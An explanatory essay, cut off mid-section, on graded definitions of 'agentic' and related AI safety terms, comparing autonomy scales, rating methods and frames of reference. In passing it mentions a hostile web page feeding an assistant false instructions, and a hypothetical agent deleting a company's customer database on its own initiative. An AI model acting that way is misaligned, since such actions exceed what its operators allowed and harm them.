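# Graded definitions of contested AI safety terms such as "agentic" and "dangerous capability"

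## Contested terms and the parts of a graded definition

A contested term is one whose users agree on some clear cases but dispute the criteria for applying it. Two important examples in AI safety are "agentic" and "dangerous capability". People call an AI system "agentic" when it acts with some independence from the person using it, and they call an ability a "dangerous capability" when it could help to cause serious harm, for example by guiding someone through making a biological weapon. Developers and regulators attach tests and safeguards to both terms without agreeing on what they cover. One response is a graded definition, which places a thing on one or more scales instead of only inside or outside a category.

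Some chat assistants run on a large language model (LLM), which generates text. Is such an assistant an agent if it can search the web and can write short programs and run them in a sealed workspace, but cannot send email, buy anything or change files elsewhere?

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defined an agent for a February 2026 study as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions, such as running code, so the company would have to count the assistant as one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) counts fetching information from a website as an agent's action, so the search tool alone would be enough. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The assistant meets this definition whenever it searches, reads the result and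 searches again.

Other definitions exclude the assistant, fully or partly. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) does not count ChatGPT on its own as agentic, and reserves the word for something like a system that carries out a whole literature review from one broad request. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, includes only those that can, in practice, choose their own tools and write to a computer. It is unclear whether a sealed workspace counts as "a computer" here. In the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an "AI agent" may be a single system that uses tools, while "agentic AI" generally means several co-ordinated agents working over long periods. By that usage, the assistant is an agent but is not agentic. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes "simple chatbots",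 yet its sample code includes a "Search agent" whose only job is to help the user search the internet and save the results.

Whether the chat assistant counts as an agent can affect how it is tested. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, invited evidence that may shape the agency's security evaluations and guidelines. Its general description of an agent system, a generative model plus software that gives it tools for "discretionary actions", would cover the chat assistant. But NIST asked only for evidence about systems that make persistent changes outside themselves, and it excluded chatbots that nobody has set up to act autonomously. The assistant is probably out of scope, although a hostile web page can still give it false instructions.

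The same request also lists safeguards for agents: human approval of consequential actions, restrictions on tools, continuous monitoring and ways to undo what an agent has done. A firm that does not regard its product as an agent has less reason to consider them.

OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* presents "ChatGPT in agent mode" as a ready-made agent. Willison describes that feature as browser automation, and points out that OpenAI also uses the word for a code library for programmers. He adds that business people often mean a replacement for human staff, which he regards as science fiction. His evidence is his own conversations and reading, not a survey of buyers, but it suggests how a buyer and a seller could sign a contract for "an agent" with different products in mind.

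Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, notes that Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned as early as 1995 that "agent" might become "a noise term". When Willison asked for definitions of the word on Twitter, he collected 211, which an AI model sorted into 13 groups.

### Why the word resists a yes-or-no test

Part of the trouble is that these terms describe properties that come in degrees. A developer can set an assistant to ask permission before every command, only before it deletes something, never, or anywhere in between. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* requires a system to perform "the majority of tasks independently" while relying on a person for critical decisions. Read literally, this requirement admits a system that handles 55 per cent of its tasks alone and excludes one that handles 45 per cent, though a user might hardly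 notice the difference. Philosophers call such terms vague. A vague term can be otherwise unproblematic. "Tall", for example, depends only on height, and people agree on what height is.

Ludwig Wittgenstein described a different difficulty in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Board games, card games and ball games share no single feature that makes them all games. Many involve competition, but a child throwing a ball against a wall has no opponent. Some depend on skill and others on luck. Games overlap the way family members do, where two share a nose and another two a way of walking, and Wittgenstein called this family resemblance.

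Much the same is true of "agent". Bent compares two papers about agents from the same AI conference. In one, the agents are LLMs in a hierarchy that makes medical decisions. In the other, they are programs that learned by trial and error to play hide-and-seek and find treasure. Bent also classes a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, though it does not improve with experience or use language. It does move through a real room and remember the map. The features all these systems share are some sort of goal and some response to circumstances, which a thermostat also has. Exact measurement would not help here, because the open question is which properties count and how much.

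Bent, by contrast, treats some properties as necessary for a system to be an agent. One is an awareness of its situation that persists between interactions. On a strict reading, this requirement excludes a coding assistant that starts each session with no memory of the last one. The same assistant is plainly an agent under Willison's definition, because the earlier steps of the conversation provide all the memory that definition requires. Any necessary condition for a family-resemblance term risks excluding something that other competent speakers consider a clear case.

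In "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie discussed another kind of term, such as "democracy" and "art". People who use such a term value the thing it names but disagree about what makes it valuable. An argument over the word is then an argument over what to aim for, and reasonable people can continue it indefinitely.

"Safe", applied to AI models, is a good candidate for a graded definition. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports on a meeting of more than forty-five researchers, engineers and policy specialists who saw openness as a source of safety. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, outsiders can inspect the model and build protections suited to their own communities. Someone whose main fear is deliberate misuse could agree with the participants on every fact about the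 model and still call the release unsafe, because the developer can never take the weights back.

"Agentic" fits Gallie's account less well, although its users have different purposes. When NIST and its AI centre gathered about 140 experts to discuss a classification of the tools that agents use, participants proposed sorting them by function, by what they can access, by the severity and reversibility of possible harm, and by reliability. People with these different purposes can each keep their own list without claiming that the others have misunderstood tools. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) compares the state of the definition to that of privacy, which the legal scholar Daniel Solove described as "a concept in disarray". Speakers can reduce this disarray by stating which meaning they intend. In marketing, where "agentic" is a word of praise, the dispute is probably closer to Gallie's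 kind.

These difficulties need different treatment. A scale can handle differences of degree. Family resemblance calls for several criteria and some rule for weighing them. Where purposes or values conflict, no scale will produce agreement, and whoever writes the definition can at most state whose purpose it serves.

### From a word to a score

Political scientists faced the same problems earlier with the term "democracy." In 2001 Robert Adcock and David Collier published a framework for measuring such concepts, which Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted for generative AI in *Position*. The framework has four levels. The background concept is the full range of meanings people attach to a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition chosen from that range and tied to things an observer could detect. The measurement instrument is the procedure for detecting them, such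 as annotation guidelines, a classifier or a scoring rule. The measurements are the resulting scores.

Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. They choose particular groups, then linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and then count the occurrences in a system's output and add them up. They consider who should do the counting only after the patterns are explicit. They complain that machine learning researchers tend to jump from the background concept straight to an instrument. Two widely used tests for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave crowdworkers only a broad definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to rely on their own ideas, for instance about whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype.

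The same four levels can be applied to "agentic", which has an unusually wide background concept. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) surveys classical computing, legal and industrial meanings. In the most basic sense, an agent is anything that does anything. In AI textbooks, an agent acts effectively to achieve goals, and in another sense it acts for somebody else's purposes. The background concept also includes Willison's sense of an agent as a replacement for staff.

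Suppose a company's security team wants to know which assistants need a human approval step. It could borrow the scope of NIST's request and define a system as agentic to the extent that it makes persistent changes outside itself that no person has approved. This definition is a systematized concept that deliberately leaves out most meanings of "agentic" and refers to something observable. The team then picks its indicators, the variables to record, which are the number of persistent outside changes (*c*) and the number of those that a person approved (*a*). The score is *c* − *a*, summed over the tasks.

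The team's instrument is a set of a hundred office tasks and a test environment that logs every use of a tool. The team also writes guidelines for the people who read the logs, under which a sent email counts as persistent but a scratch file deleted with the workspace does not. It then runs the tasks to get the measurements. The chat assistant with search and a sealed workspace might score 0. The same assistant with access to the company's mail and code might score 140, if it makes 150 persistent changes and a person approves ten of them. The choice of tasks matters a good deal, since almost any assistant would score 0 on a hundred trivia questions.

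Suppose that two engineers object to the zero. One has noticed that the assistant filled in a form on a website and the log recorded this as reading. Better logging will fix that fault in the instrument. Her colleague thinks that an assistant which plans and carries out a twenty-step search by itself is agentic even if it changes nothing. Better logging cannot resolve his objection, because he disputes the systematized concept. Wallach and colleagues regard this separation of conceptual from operational disputes as the main benefit of the framework. The separation also lets more people take part, because a policymaker or an ordinary user may be unable to assess scoring code but can still argue about a definition. Wallach and colleagues call the checking of scores and instruments "interrogation". This was not a separate step in the shorter version by Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating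 Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, which warns that the framework will not solve every problem and will often just expose how far an evaluation falls short of its designers' hopes.

### The parts

A graded definition is a systematized concept with some standard components. The table's example of a reference case comes from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, whom Bent quotes. The other examples come from *The 2025 AI Agent Index*.

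| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | One property that counts towards applying the term | Autonomy |
| Level | One ordered step on a criterion's scale, with a description of what earns it | "Intermediate" autonomy: the system does most tasks alone but needs a person for critical decisions |
| Reference case | A known example whose position the authors fix in advance, for comparison with others | Prompting a model once is clearly not an agent; a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps clearly is |
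| Combination rule | The procedure that turns ratings on several criteria into one score or verdict | A system must meet all the agency criteria, at least one impact criterion and all the practicality criteria |
| Cut-off | The score or level at which the verdict changes | Intermediate autonomy is enough; anything lower keeps a system out |

A definition can use graded criteria and still produce a yes-or-no classification, as the Index's rules show. Authors who want to avoid that classification can instead publish a profile, which reports a system's rating on each criterion. Bent does this for agenticness, the degree to which a system has the properties commonly associated with an agent.

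Any such scheme can be judged on its reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely repeated ratings of the same thing agree, whether they come from the same rater or different ones. Validity is how well a score measures the concept it is meant to measure. A reliable scheme is not necessarily valid. For example, a rule that rated how agentic systems are by counting the letters in their names would give perfectly consistent scores, but they would not measure how agentic the systems are.

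### The case for a plain yes or no

A good binary test avoids most of the work that a graded definition requires. Willison argues that jargon is useful only if the speaker can be confident that the listener shares the definition, and that people can remember a definition one sentence long. A programmer can look at the code and see whether an LLM calls tools in a loop, without a panel of raters or a table of weights.

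Binary definitions are even more attractive for rules and contracts. Before building a product, a company can find out whether a duty will apply, and two officials who examine the same product are more likely to reach the same answer. A binary test also has only one boundary to dispute, whereas a scheme with five criteria and three levels for each has ten. A company can argue for the lower rating at every one of them, then dispute the weights. Legislatures accept a similar trade when they set a fixed voting age, even though people mature by degrees.

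A cutoff on a graded scale causes errors near the cutoff. *Mind The Gap* (2026) gives an example from proposals that would define agentic AI as Levels 4 and 5 on a scale of autonomy. Level 3 systems, which use a single model to plan and carry out actions in several steps, would then have "a *de facto* safe harbour" although they already have the tools and the loop that create the risk. This objection is to where the cutoff sits, so moving it to Level 3 would answer it, but any cutoff gives developers a reason to stop just short of it.

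A binary test also omits information that some users need. Willison's definition covers both the chat assistant and a system that works unattended for hours on a company's servers. This does no harm among programmers, because they can ask a follow-up question. But a security team deciding which actions need approval learns very little from hearing that both are agents.

The short definitions are also less precise than they look. OpenAI excludes applications that do not use an LLM "to control workflow execution", but control comes in degrees. An assistant that decides whether to search, but always answers after one search, controls only some of its workflow.

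Bent combines minimum requirements with graded dimensions for the systems that meet them. This gives a vacuum cleaner and a research system comparable descriptions while excluding basic chatbots. The minimum requirements are harder to apply to the assistant with search and code. Bent calls LLMs with tool access "a significant edge case" and makes their classification depend on how the developer has built the tools, so two assistants with similar designs can be classified differently.

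## Criteria and levels for calling a system agentic

### Early statements, 1995 to 2023

The idea that one program can be more of an agent than another is older than large language models. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) distinguishes a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. In the weak sense, an agent is a computer system, something like a Unix process, that operates without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds promptly to changes around it and sometimes takes the initiative in pursuing a goal. Researchers who use the stronger notion also think of agents, or build them, in human terms such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. This gives two levels of agency, and a system can reach the higher one simply because its designers describe it as having beliefs.

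*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) names four properties that a system can have to varying degrees. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without human intervention. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if designed or trained for a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions build on one another over time or depend on predictions about the distant future. A travel assistant that buys a ticket when told "get me to Lisbon on Friday" has more underspecification and directness of impact than one that fills in a form and waits for its user to click.

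*The AI Agent Index* (2025), an early catalogue of deployed systems, adopted these four properties and described agentic systems as having a combination of them "to some significant degree". Raters must decide for themselves what degree is significant and how many of the properties a system needs.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, also from 2023, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, defines agentic systems as those that can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision. Its four dimensions are goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. Bent matches independent execution with Chan and colleagues' directness of impact, and goal complexity with their long-term planning. But the two lists are not interchangeable, because a robot in a tidy warehouse and one in a busy street could have the same four ratings under Chan and colleagues'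 scheme and still differ in environmental complexity.

### The driving scale

A rater needs levels as well as criteria, and the usual model is the levels of automation used for cars. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, traces the practice of ranking automation to an earlier ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

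The car scale, SAE J3016, comes from the Society of Automotive Engineers. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 a single automated function helps, and at Level 2 several functions work together while the driver stays engaged. A Level 3 car handles all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver under specific conditions, and a Level 5 car never needs one. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, point out that these levels combine three variables: how restricted the car's environment is, who is responsible for difficult manoeuvres, and how much the car relies on a human as a fallback.

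The scale works partly because every car has the same job. An AI agent has no single job, so a level such as "does most tasks alone" means little until somebody lists the tasks. Cihon and colleagues also compare several scales from other fields, which measure different things. At level 3 on one scale, a medical robot carries out a plan that a person has chosen and oversees. On another, drawn from tests of AI systems, level 3 means completing tasks that take a person from under an hour to a few hours.

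### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four ladders

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted the driving scale to AI agents in general. They compared seven definitions of an agent published between 1995 and 2024 and drew from them four dimensions, each with six levels. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect an environment. Goal complexity is how complicated an agent's goals can be, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do. The "principal" in the table is the person or group, or occasionally another AI system, that directs the agent.

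| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Observes without affecting anything | Pursues no goal, so is not an agent | Can do no task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one task automatically; the principal directly oversees the rest | Minor impact in a simulation | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
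| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal must be ready to take control at any time | Minor impact through human intermediaries, or intermediate impact in a simulation | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions | Minor physical impact, intermediate impact through intermediaries, or comprehensive impact in a simulation | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across domains that need different cognitive abilities |
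| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances; the principal keeps oversight outside them | Intermediate physical impact, or comprehensive impact through intermediaries | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard in themselves | Works across most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Comprehensive physical impact | Can also generate its own goals without limit and interpret vague ones | Does every human cognitive task |

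The efficacy column comes from a matrix. Along one side is the agent's causal impact: none, minor, intermediate or comprehensive. Minor effects are local and temporary, intermediate ones are substantial and lasting, and comprehensive impact approaches full control. Along the other side is the kind of environment: simulated, mediated (the agent affects the outside world only through people) or physical. If the three degrees of actual impact count as *i* = 1, 2, 3 and the three environments as *e* = 1, 2, 3, every cell of the matrix follows the formula

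*E* = *i* + *e* − 1,

with *E* = 0 for a system that only observes. One step of causal power is therefore worth exactly one step of environment. An agent with complete control of a simulation gets the same E.3 as a robot that can nudge a few real objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the matrix as a heuristic whose weights may need to change, and they suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility.

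None of the environment categories clearly fits an agent that acts directly on live software, and this gap matters more than the weights. Suppose an agent deletes a company's customer database on its own initiative. The environment is not simulated. It is not mediated, because no person had to turn the agent's output into an effect, and it is not physical, because that category covers agents that interact with tangible objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel introduce efficacy with the example of a system that executes market transactions worth millions of dollars, which is equally hard to classify. They describe Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools as acting "primarily" in a mediated environment, while noting that it can also affect the world more directly through software. Many current agents work mainly by changing live software, and a rater has to label each one's environment mediated or physical, two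 categories that are one level apart, even though neither fits well.

They also suggest measuring impact by empowerment, a number from 0 to 1 that captures how far an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. Minor impact would lie below 0.33 and comprehensive impact would begin at 0.67. They give no reason for dividing the range into thirds.

Goal complexity is harder to grade. Turning off a light is simpler than setting a country's interest rate, but most goals a rater cares about lie between the two. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose several indicators: the number of steps in the plan, the time a person would need for the same task, the number of objectives the agent must trade off, and any constraints ("achieve X without letting Y happen"). They also link the levels to classes of computational problem, but the classes don't distinguish levels 3 and 4, because both are matched with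 NP, which contains problems whose solutions are quick to check but can be slow to find. The rater still has to judge whether an agent pursues its subgoals "in a fairly direct manner".

### Bent's minimum requirements and five dimensions

Before anyone grades a system, it must meet Bent's three minimum requirements:

- It must take actions that change its environment meaningfully and persistently, in ways that other parts of the system or outside observers can detect.
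- It must pursue goals through planning in several steps, and the goals must adapt to circumstances.
- It must keep some representation of its environment between interactions and use it in decisions.

Systems that pass then receive one of three levels on each of five dimensions.

| Dimension | Threshold | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | Fixed set of actions: a factory arm that picks parts from known locations | Several kinds of input, flexible choice of actions, basic use of tools: a delivery robot | New combinations of actions in unstructured surroundings: a household robot that cooks |
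| Goal-directed behaviour | Adapts its approach to a goal in a narrow domain: a warehouse stock system | Coordinates goals that depend on one another: a project management assistant | Forms abstract goals and revises its plans: a tutor that aims to develop critical thinking |
| Temporal coherence | Short-term memory: a smart home that keeps recent settings | Memory that persists across sessions: a personal assistant | Layered memory over several time scales: a research system that recalls experiments which failed months ago |
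| Learning and adaptation | Learns in separate training sessions: a document classifier | Learns during operation and handles common variations: factory quality control | Learns continuously and transfers what it learns: traffic control across a city's districts |
| Autonomy | Follows preset fallbacks when known errors occur: a trading program | Diagnoses problems and picks a remedy: an inspection drone | Invents remedies for new kinds of failure: a factory control system |

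Many readers will find it easier to compare a system to a delivery robot or a smart home than to interpret "minor impact". But the examples combine several properties. A household robot that cooks has good perception, uses varied tools and works in a messy room, and a rater may have to assess a system with only two of these properties.

Three of the dimensions extend a minimum requirement, but learning and autonomy do not. Bent nevertheless excludes static expert systems, which apply stored rules to give advice, partly because they cannot learn. Her example of a robot vacuum cleaner qualifies, although it cannot learn either. Its place on the learning scale is unclear because even the lowest level involves some learning. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid this problem by starting every scale at zero.

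*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) keeps the five dimensions and divides them into components. Environmental interaction now includes navigation, tool use, spatial analysis, consistency and robustness. It also includes the agent's architecture, which may be deliberative (reasoning from an internal model of the world), reactive (following rules that link conditions to actions) or a hybrid. The survey collects tests for these components, such as a navigation score that rewards short routes. Architecture is an odd item on the list because it describes how an agent works internally rather than how well it deals with its surroundings.

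### Feng's five user roles

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, uses a single criterion, autonomy, which it defines as how far the developer has designed the agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, and may be another AI system. The paper's five levels correspond to five roles for the user. It illustrates them with the same agent, which can browse the web, run code and write documents, and the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

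As an **operator** (Level 1), the user plans the research and does much of it, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. As a **collaborator** (Level 2), the user edits a plan drafted by the agent, divides the work with it and can take over its part at any time. As a **consultant** (Level 3), the user gives advice while the agent leads, asks which literature deserves a closer look and accepts requests for changes, though the user may be unable to take control directly. As an **approver** (Level 4), the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs permission for a consequential action. As an **observer** (Level 5), the user can read the logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off-switch.

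Feng and colleagues classified products as they stood in June 2025. They put Microsoft Copilot at Level 1, OpenAI's Operator at Level 2, Gemini Deep Research at Level 3, the coding agent Devin at Level 4 and the automated research system The AI Scientist at Level 5. The difference between neighbouring levels can be small. For example, before writing a final report, a Level 3 agent might ask the user what a good report should contain, whereas a Level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it.

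The levels cannot be measuring capability, because the model, the tools and the computer stay the same throughout the example. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action, while a weak agent can have high autonomy if its job is simple, such as processing figures in the background all day with a calculator as its only tool. Feng and colleagues say that the calculator agent has little agency, meaning little capacity to form an intention and carry it out, because it has only one tool.

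If autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, a customer can specify it in a contract or a regulator can cap it. If it rose with capability, a developer could limit it only by building a weaker model. Feng and colleagues propose that a third party issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. They also warn against reading a level as a measure of danger. An agent that can earn money once its user clicks "approve" poses much the same risk as one that can earn it without approval. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. That is sensible on average, but it could overstate the protection provided by an approval step that users click through without reading.

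The roles combine what the user *can* do with what the user *has to* do, but a product can separate the two. For example, a coding agent might work for an hour without asking the user anything, even though the user can take over at any moment. It would give the user Level 2 controls while behaving like a Level 4 agent.

The result of the proposed test also depends on the agent's capability. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no user. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is at Level 5. If not, the testers add approvals, then consultation and so on until it passes, and its level is set by the least user involvement it needed to pass. An incompetent agent whose developer gave it no way to ask for help is at Level 5 by the definition of autonomy, but it fails the first round and cannot use the help offered in later rounds. Even for competent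 agents, the result depends on how hard the tasks are. A tester who wants to measure design alone would do better to choose tasks that the agent can certainly complete and count how often it stops to ask.

### Which criteria the schemes share

| What the criterion covers | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
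| Acting without a person | Directness of impact | Independent execution | Autonomy | Autonomy | User's role |
| Goals and planning | Goal-directedness; long-term planning | Goal complexity | Goal complexity | Goal-directed behaviour | – |
| The environment | Directness of impact | Environmental complexity | Efficacy | Environmental interaction | – |
| Loose instructions | Underspecification | – | Only at level 5 of goal complexity | – | – |
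| Learning or adapting | – | Adaptability | – | Learning and adaptation | – |
| Breadth of tasks | – | – | Generality | – | – |
| Memory | – | – | – | Temporal coherence | – |

All five schemes include a criterion for acting without a person, and all but Feng's include one for goals. This agrees with Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI. As quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, the framework lists independent planning and action over several steps as common features of agents.

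The agreement is weaker than it appears in the table because "autonomy" means different things in different columns. Bent mainly grades how well a system handles errors without guidance. She puts her example, a trading program, at the lowest level because it can only follow preset fallbacks. Feng and colleagues would put the same program at Level 4 or 5 if nobody had to approve its trades. A claim that a system has "high autonomy" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the scheme.

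The criteria in the lower rows are more disputable. The argument for including learning is that a system that learns in use can come to exceed its rating, and the argument for memory is that an agent needs it for any job lasting longer than one session. Generality is the least convincing as a mark of agency. A self-driving car is clearly an agent even though it does only one kind of job, while a chatbot that can discuss anything is a doubtful case. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that not every definition they surveyed mentions generality. They include it partly because it helps people forecast a system's impact, which is a good reason to record it but does not make a broader system more of an agent.

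### Are the criteria independent?

Some criteria overlap by definition, so a single change can lower a system's level on two of them. Suppose a hospital changes its rules so that a doctor must carry out every treatment that an AI system recommends. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, this moves the system from a physical environment to a mediated one, which lowers its efficacy and probably its autonomy too. By contrast, Chan and colleagues' directness of impact combines the effect on the world and the absence of a human in a single rating, so a low score may reflect either a harmless system or a closely supervised one.

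Other links between the dimensions are matters of fact, and Bent describes several. A system that keeps better track of the past can build a better model of its surroundings. Learning depends on retained history, and a system that learns can pursue more detailed goals, which give its developers a reason to improve its learning. She concludes that the dimensions are interconnected but holds that raters can still evaluate each separately.

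It is reasonable to assess correlated criteria separately, just as doctors record both height and weight even though tall people tend to be heavier. Systems that match on one criterion often differ on another. The robot vacuum cleaner has memory without learning, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the Go-playing program AlphaGo above ChatGPT-3.5 in autonomy but below it in generality. It is much harder to imagine Bent's advanced tutor, which revises its objectives as a student progresses, with only the short-term memory of her smart home. Five dimensions with three levels each allow 243 profiles, but many of them probably cannot occur.

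The strength of the links is unknown. Bent argues for them from how the capacities work, and illustrates her scheme with only four kinds of system, one of them theoretical. Measuring a correlation would require ratings of dozens of real systems. Until someone collects these, it isn't safe to treat high ratings on memory, learning and goals as three separate pieces of evidence that a system is agentic.

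### What to fix before rating

Raters can agree on every definition and still give different answers because they are rating different things. A language model on its own only produces text. The same model in a coding tool can edit files and run programs. If a bank installs the tool and gives it access to live accounts, it can move money. A rater who says that "the model" has an efficacy of E.3 has probably rated the tool or the installation without noticing.

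Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that the profile of one underlying model "may vary hugely" with its environment and tools. Their comparison includes a chatbot without tools, a model with tools and a car service on public roads. The comparison is legitimate because each label specifies what is being classified, but it doesn't support conclusions about the underlying models. Feng and colleagues tie each certificate to a fixed set of specifications and a fixed environment. Adding a tool that can alter a database invalidates the certificate, and moving from a document editor to a shared whiteboard may also invalidate it.

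Settings also make systems harder to grade. AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, lets a developer choose whether an agent consults a person always, only about when to stop, or never, so a one-word edit can move a product from one end of the scale to the other. By default, AutoGen also runs agent-written code inside a container, a sealed-off environment that protects the host computer. Cihon and colleagues found that most of the applications they examined kept the framework's defaults, but one, Composio, consistently switched off the container.

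Whether to rate the default or the most capable configuration depends on who will use the rating. A security team needs a rating of the most capable configuration that a user can reach, because an attacker or an impatient employee may reach it. Feng and colleagues' certificates follow this approach, since the developer has to show that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher. However, this approach puts every product that lets any user turn off approvals at Level 4 or 5, so the rating no longer separates a cautious design from a reckless one. An ordinary buyer learns more from a rating of the default, but a developer could earn a low one by shipping the product with approvals on and a prominent button to turn them off. The simplest remedy is to publish both ratings and name the settings behind each.

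Even a system's settings do not determine how people use it. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. A user whom the developer intended to be a collaborator may end up as an observer. To rate the deployment rather than the product, an evaluator has to watch people use the system.

### Rating from documents or from code

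The easiest way to rate a system is to read about it. Bent based her illustrations on documented or theoretical capabilities, and Feng and colleagues classified products from public releases and demonstrations. Documents describe the intended use well, and an outsider can read them without the developer's permission. But they are poor evidence about anything the developer prefers not to discuss. Only 19.4 per cent of the systems in *The AI Agent Index* disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10 per cent reported an external safety evaluation. A rater who finds no mention of an approval step cannot tell whether the product lacks one or the documents omit it.

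Cihon and colleagues read the code of ten applications built on AutoGen and graded each on five attributes, with three levels per attribute. Two attributes concern impact: which actions the system can take, and how well its environment contains them. The other three concern oversight: whether interactions between agents follow a fixed course, how often the system consults a person, and how well people can observe it. For each attribute, the raters looked for particular settings. For consultation, an agent gets the lowest autonomy level if it always consults a person and the highest if it never does. For actions, an application gets the top level unless its developer has switched off code execution, since code can do almost anything that software can do.

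Three researchers rated the applications and reached a consensus. Eight of the ten applications reached the top level for actions, and seven reached the top level for never consulting a person, though all ten kept some kind of log or display. The ratings cover what the developers permitted, not what the agents did, and ten applications from one framework cannot represent agents in general.

The method's main advantage is that it does not require running the agent. This makes inspection cheap, removes the risk of harm during the test and allows it to happen before release. With some automation, inspection could cover thousands of open-source projects. It could cover commercial products only if their developers share the code.

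Rating a system's autonomy from its code still requires judgement. Cihon and colleagues describe two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, as having one component that needs a human and others that run without one. Their coding guide places such mixtures at the middle level, but the consensus ratings for human involvement gave GraphRAG the lowest level of autonomy and Dream Team the highest. The raters may have had good reasons, perhaps based on which component does the important work, but a second team using the same guide could easily reach different ratings.

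An inspector also cannot tell from the code how an agent behaves in unusual environments, or whether its user reads the requests for approval. Feng and colleagues make this their main criticism of code inspection, which they accept only as a preliminary step. Code is good evidence of permissions and containment, and a developer's documents are good evidence of intended tasks. To assess goal complexity or learning, a rater usually has to run the system.

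### Does agency depend on the observer?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They argue that evidence about a system, such as a rock, a thermostat or a robot, is not enough on its own to decide whether it has agency. Any measurement of agency, in their view, is relative to a reference frame, which is a set of choices that the observer brings. To support this, they argue that each of the properties earlier theorists considered essential to agency depends on such a frame.

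Whether a system seems agentic may depend on where an observer draws its boundary. A thermostat alone opens and closes a circuit, but a thermostat and boiler together keep a room at 20 degrees as the weather changes, which sounds much more like pursuing a goal. Similarly, a language model by itself only outputs text, while a system that includes the model and its tools can book flights.

An advocate of graded definitions can accept that agency is relative to a frame of reference. Speed is relative too, but speed limits are still enforceable because everyone has agreed to measure speed against the road. A grading scheme can fix its frame in the same way, by stating the object being rated, its configuration, the tasks and the goal that the rater should assume. Any disagreement between two raters who follow the scheme is then about facts.

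The reply answers the charge that ratings are arbitrary, but it does not show that any particular frame is right. The road is an obvious frame for cars, but agents have no equally obvious one, and a security team and a buyer have reasons to choose differently. The goal is the hardest part to settle. Chan and colleagues require only that a system act "as if" someone had designed or trained it for an objective, so the rater has to suppose an objective first. A video recommendation system looks strongly goal-directed to a rater who supposes that its objective is to maximise viewing time, but the same recommendations may look almost random to a rater who supposes that its objective is to inform people.

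## Judging systems by comparison with reference cases

Raters can work from a common frame if they judge whether a new system has more or less of a property than the same few known systems. A rater who can't decide whether a coding assistant "does most tasks alone" may easily say that it is more autonomous than a spell-checker and less so than a driverless taxi. AI developers use a similar method when they define a dangerous capability by how much a model adds to what people can already do with an internet search.

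### Prototypes

People seem to sort everyday things in much the same way. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed prototype theory, which holds that many categories have better and worse members, the best being the prototypes. She told one group of volunteers that a retriever is "a very doggy dog" and a Pekinese less so.

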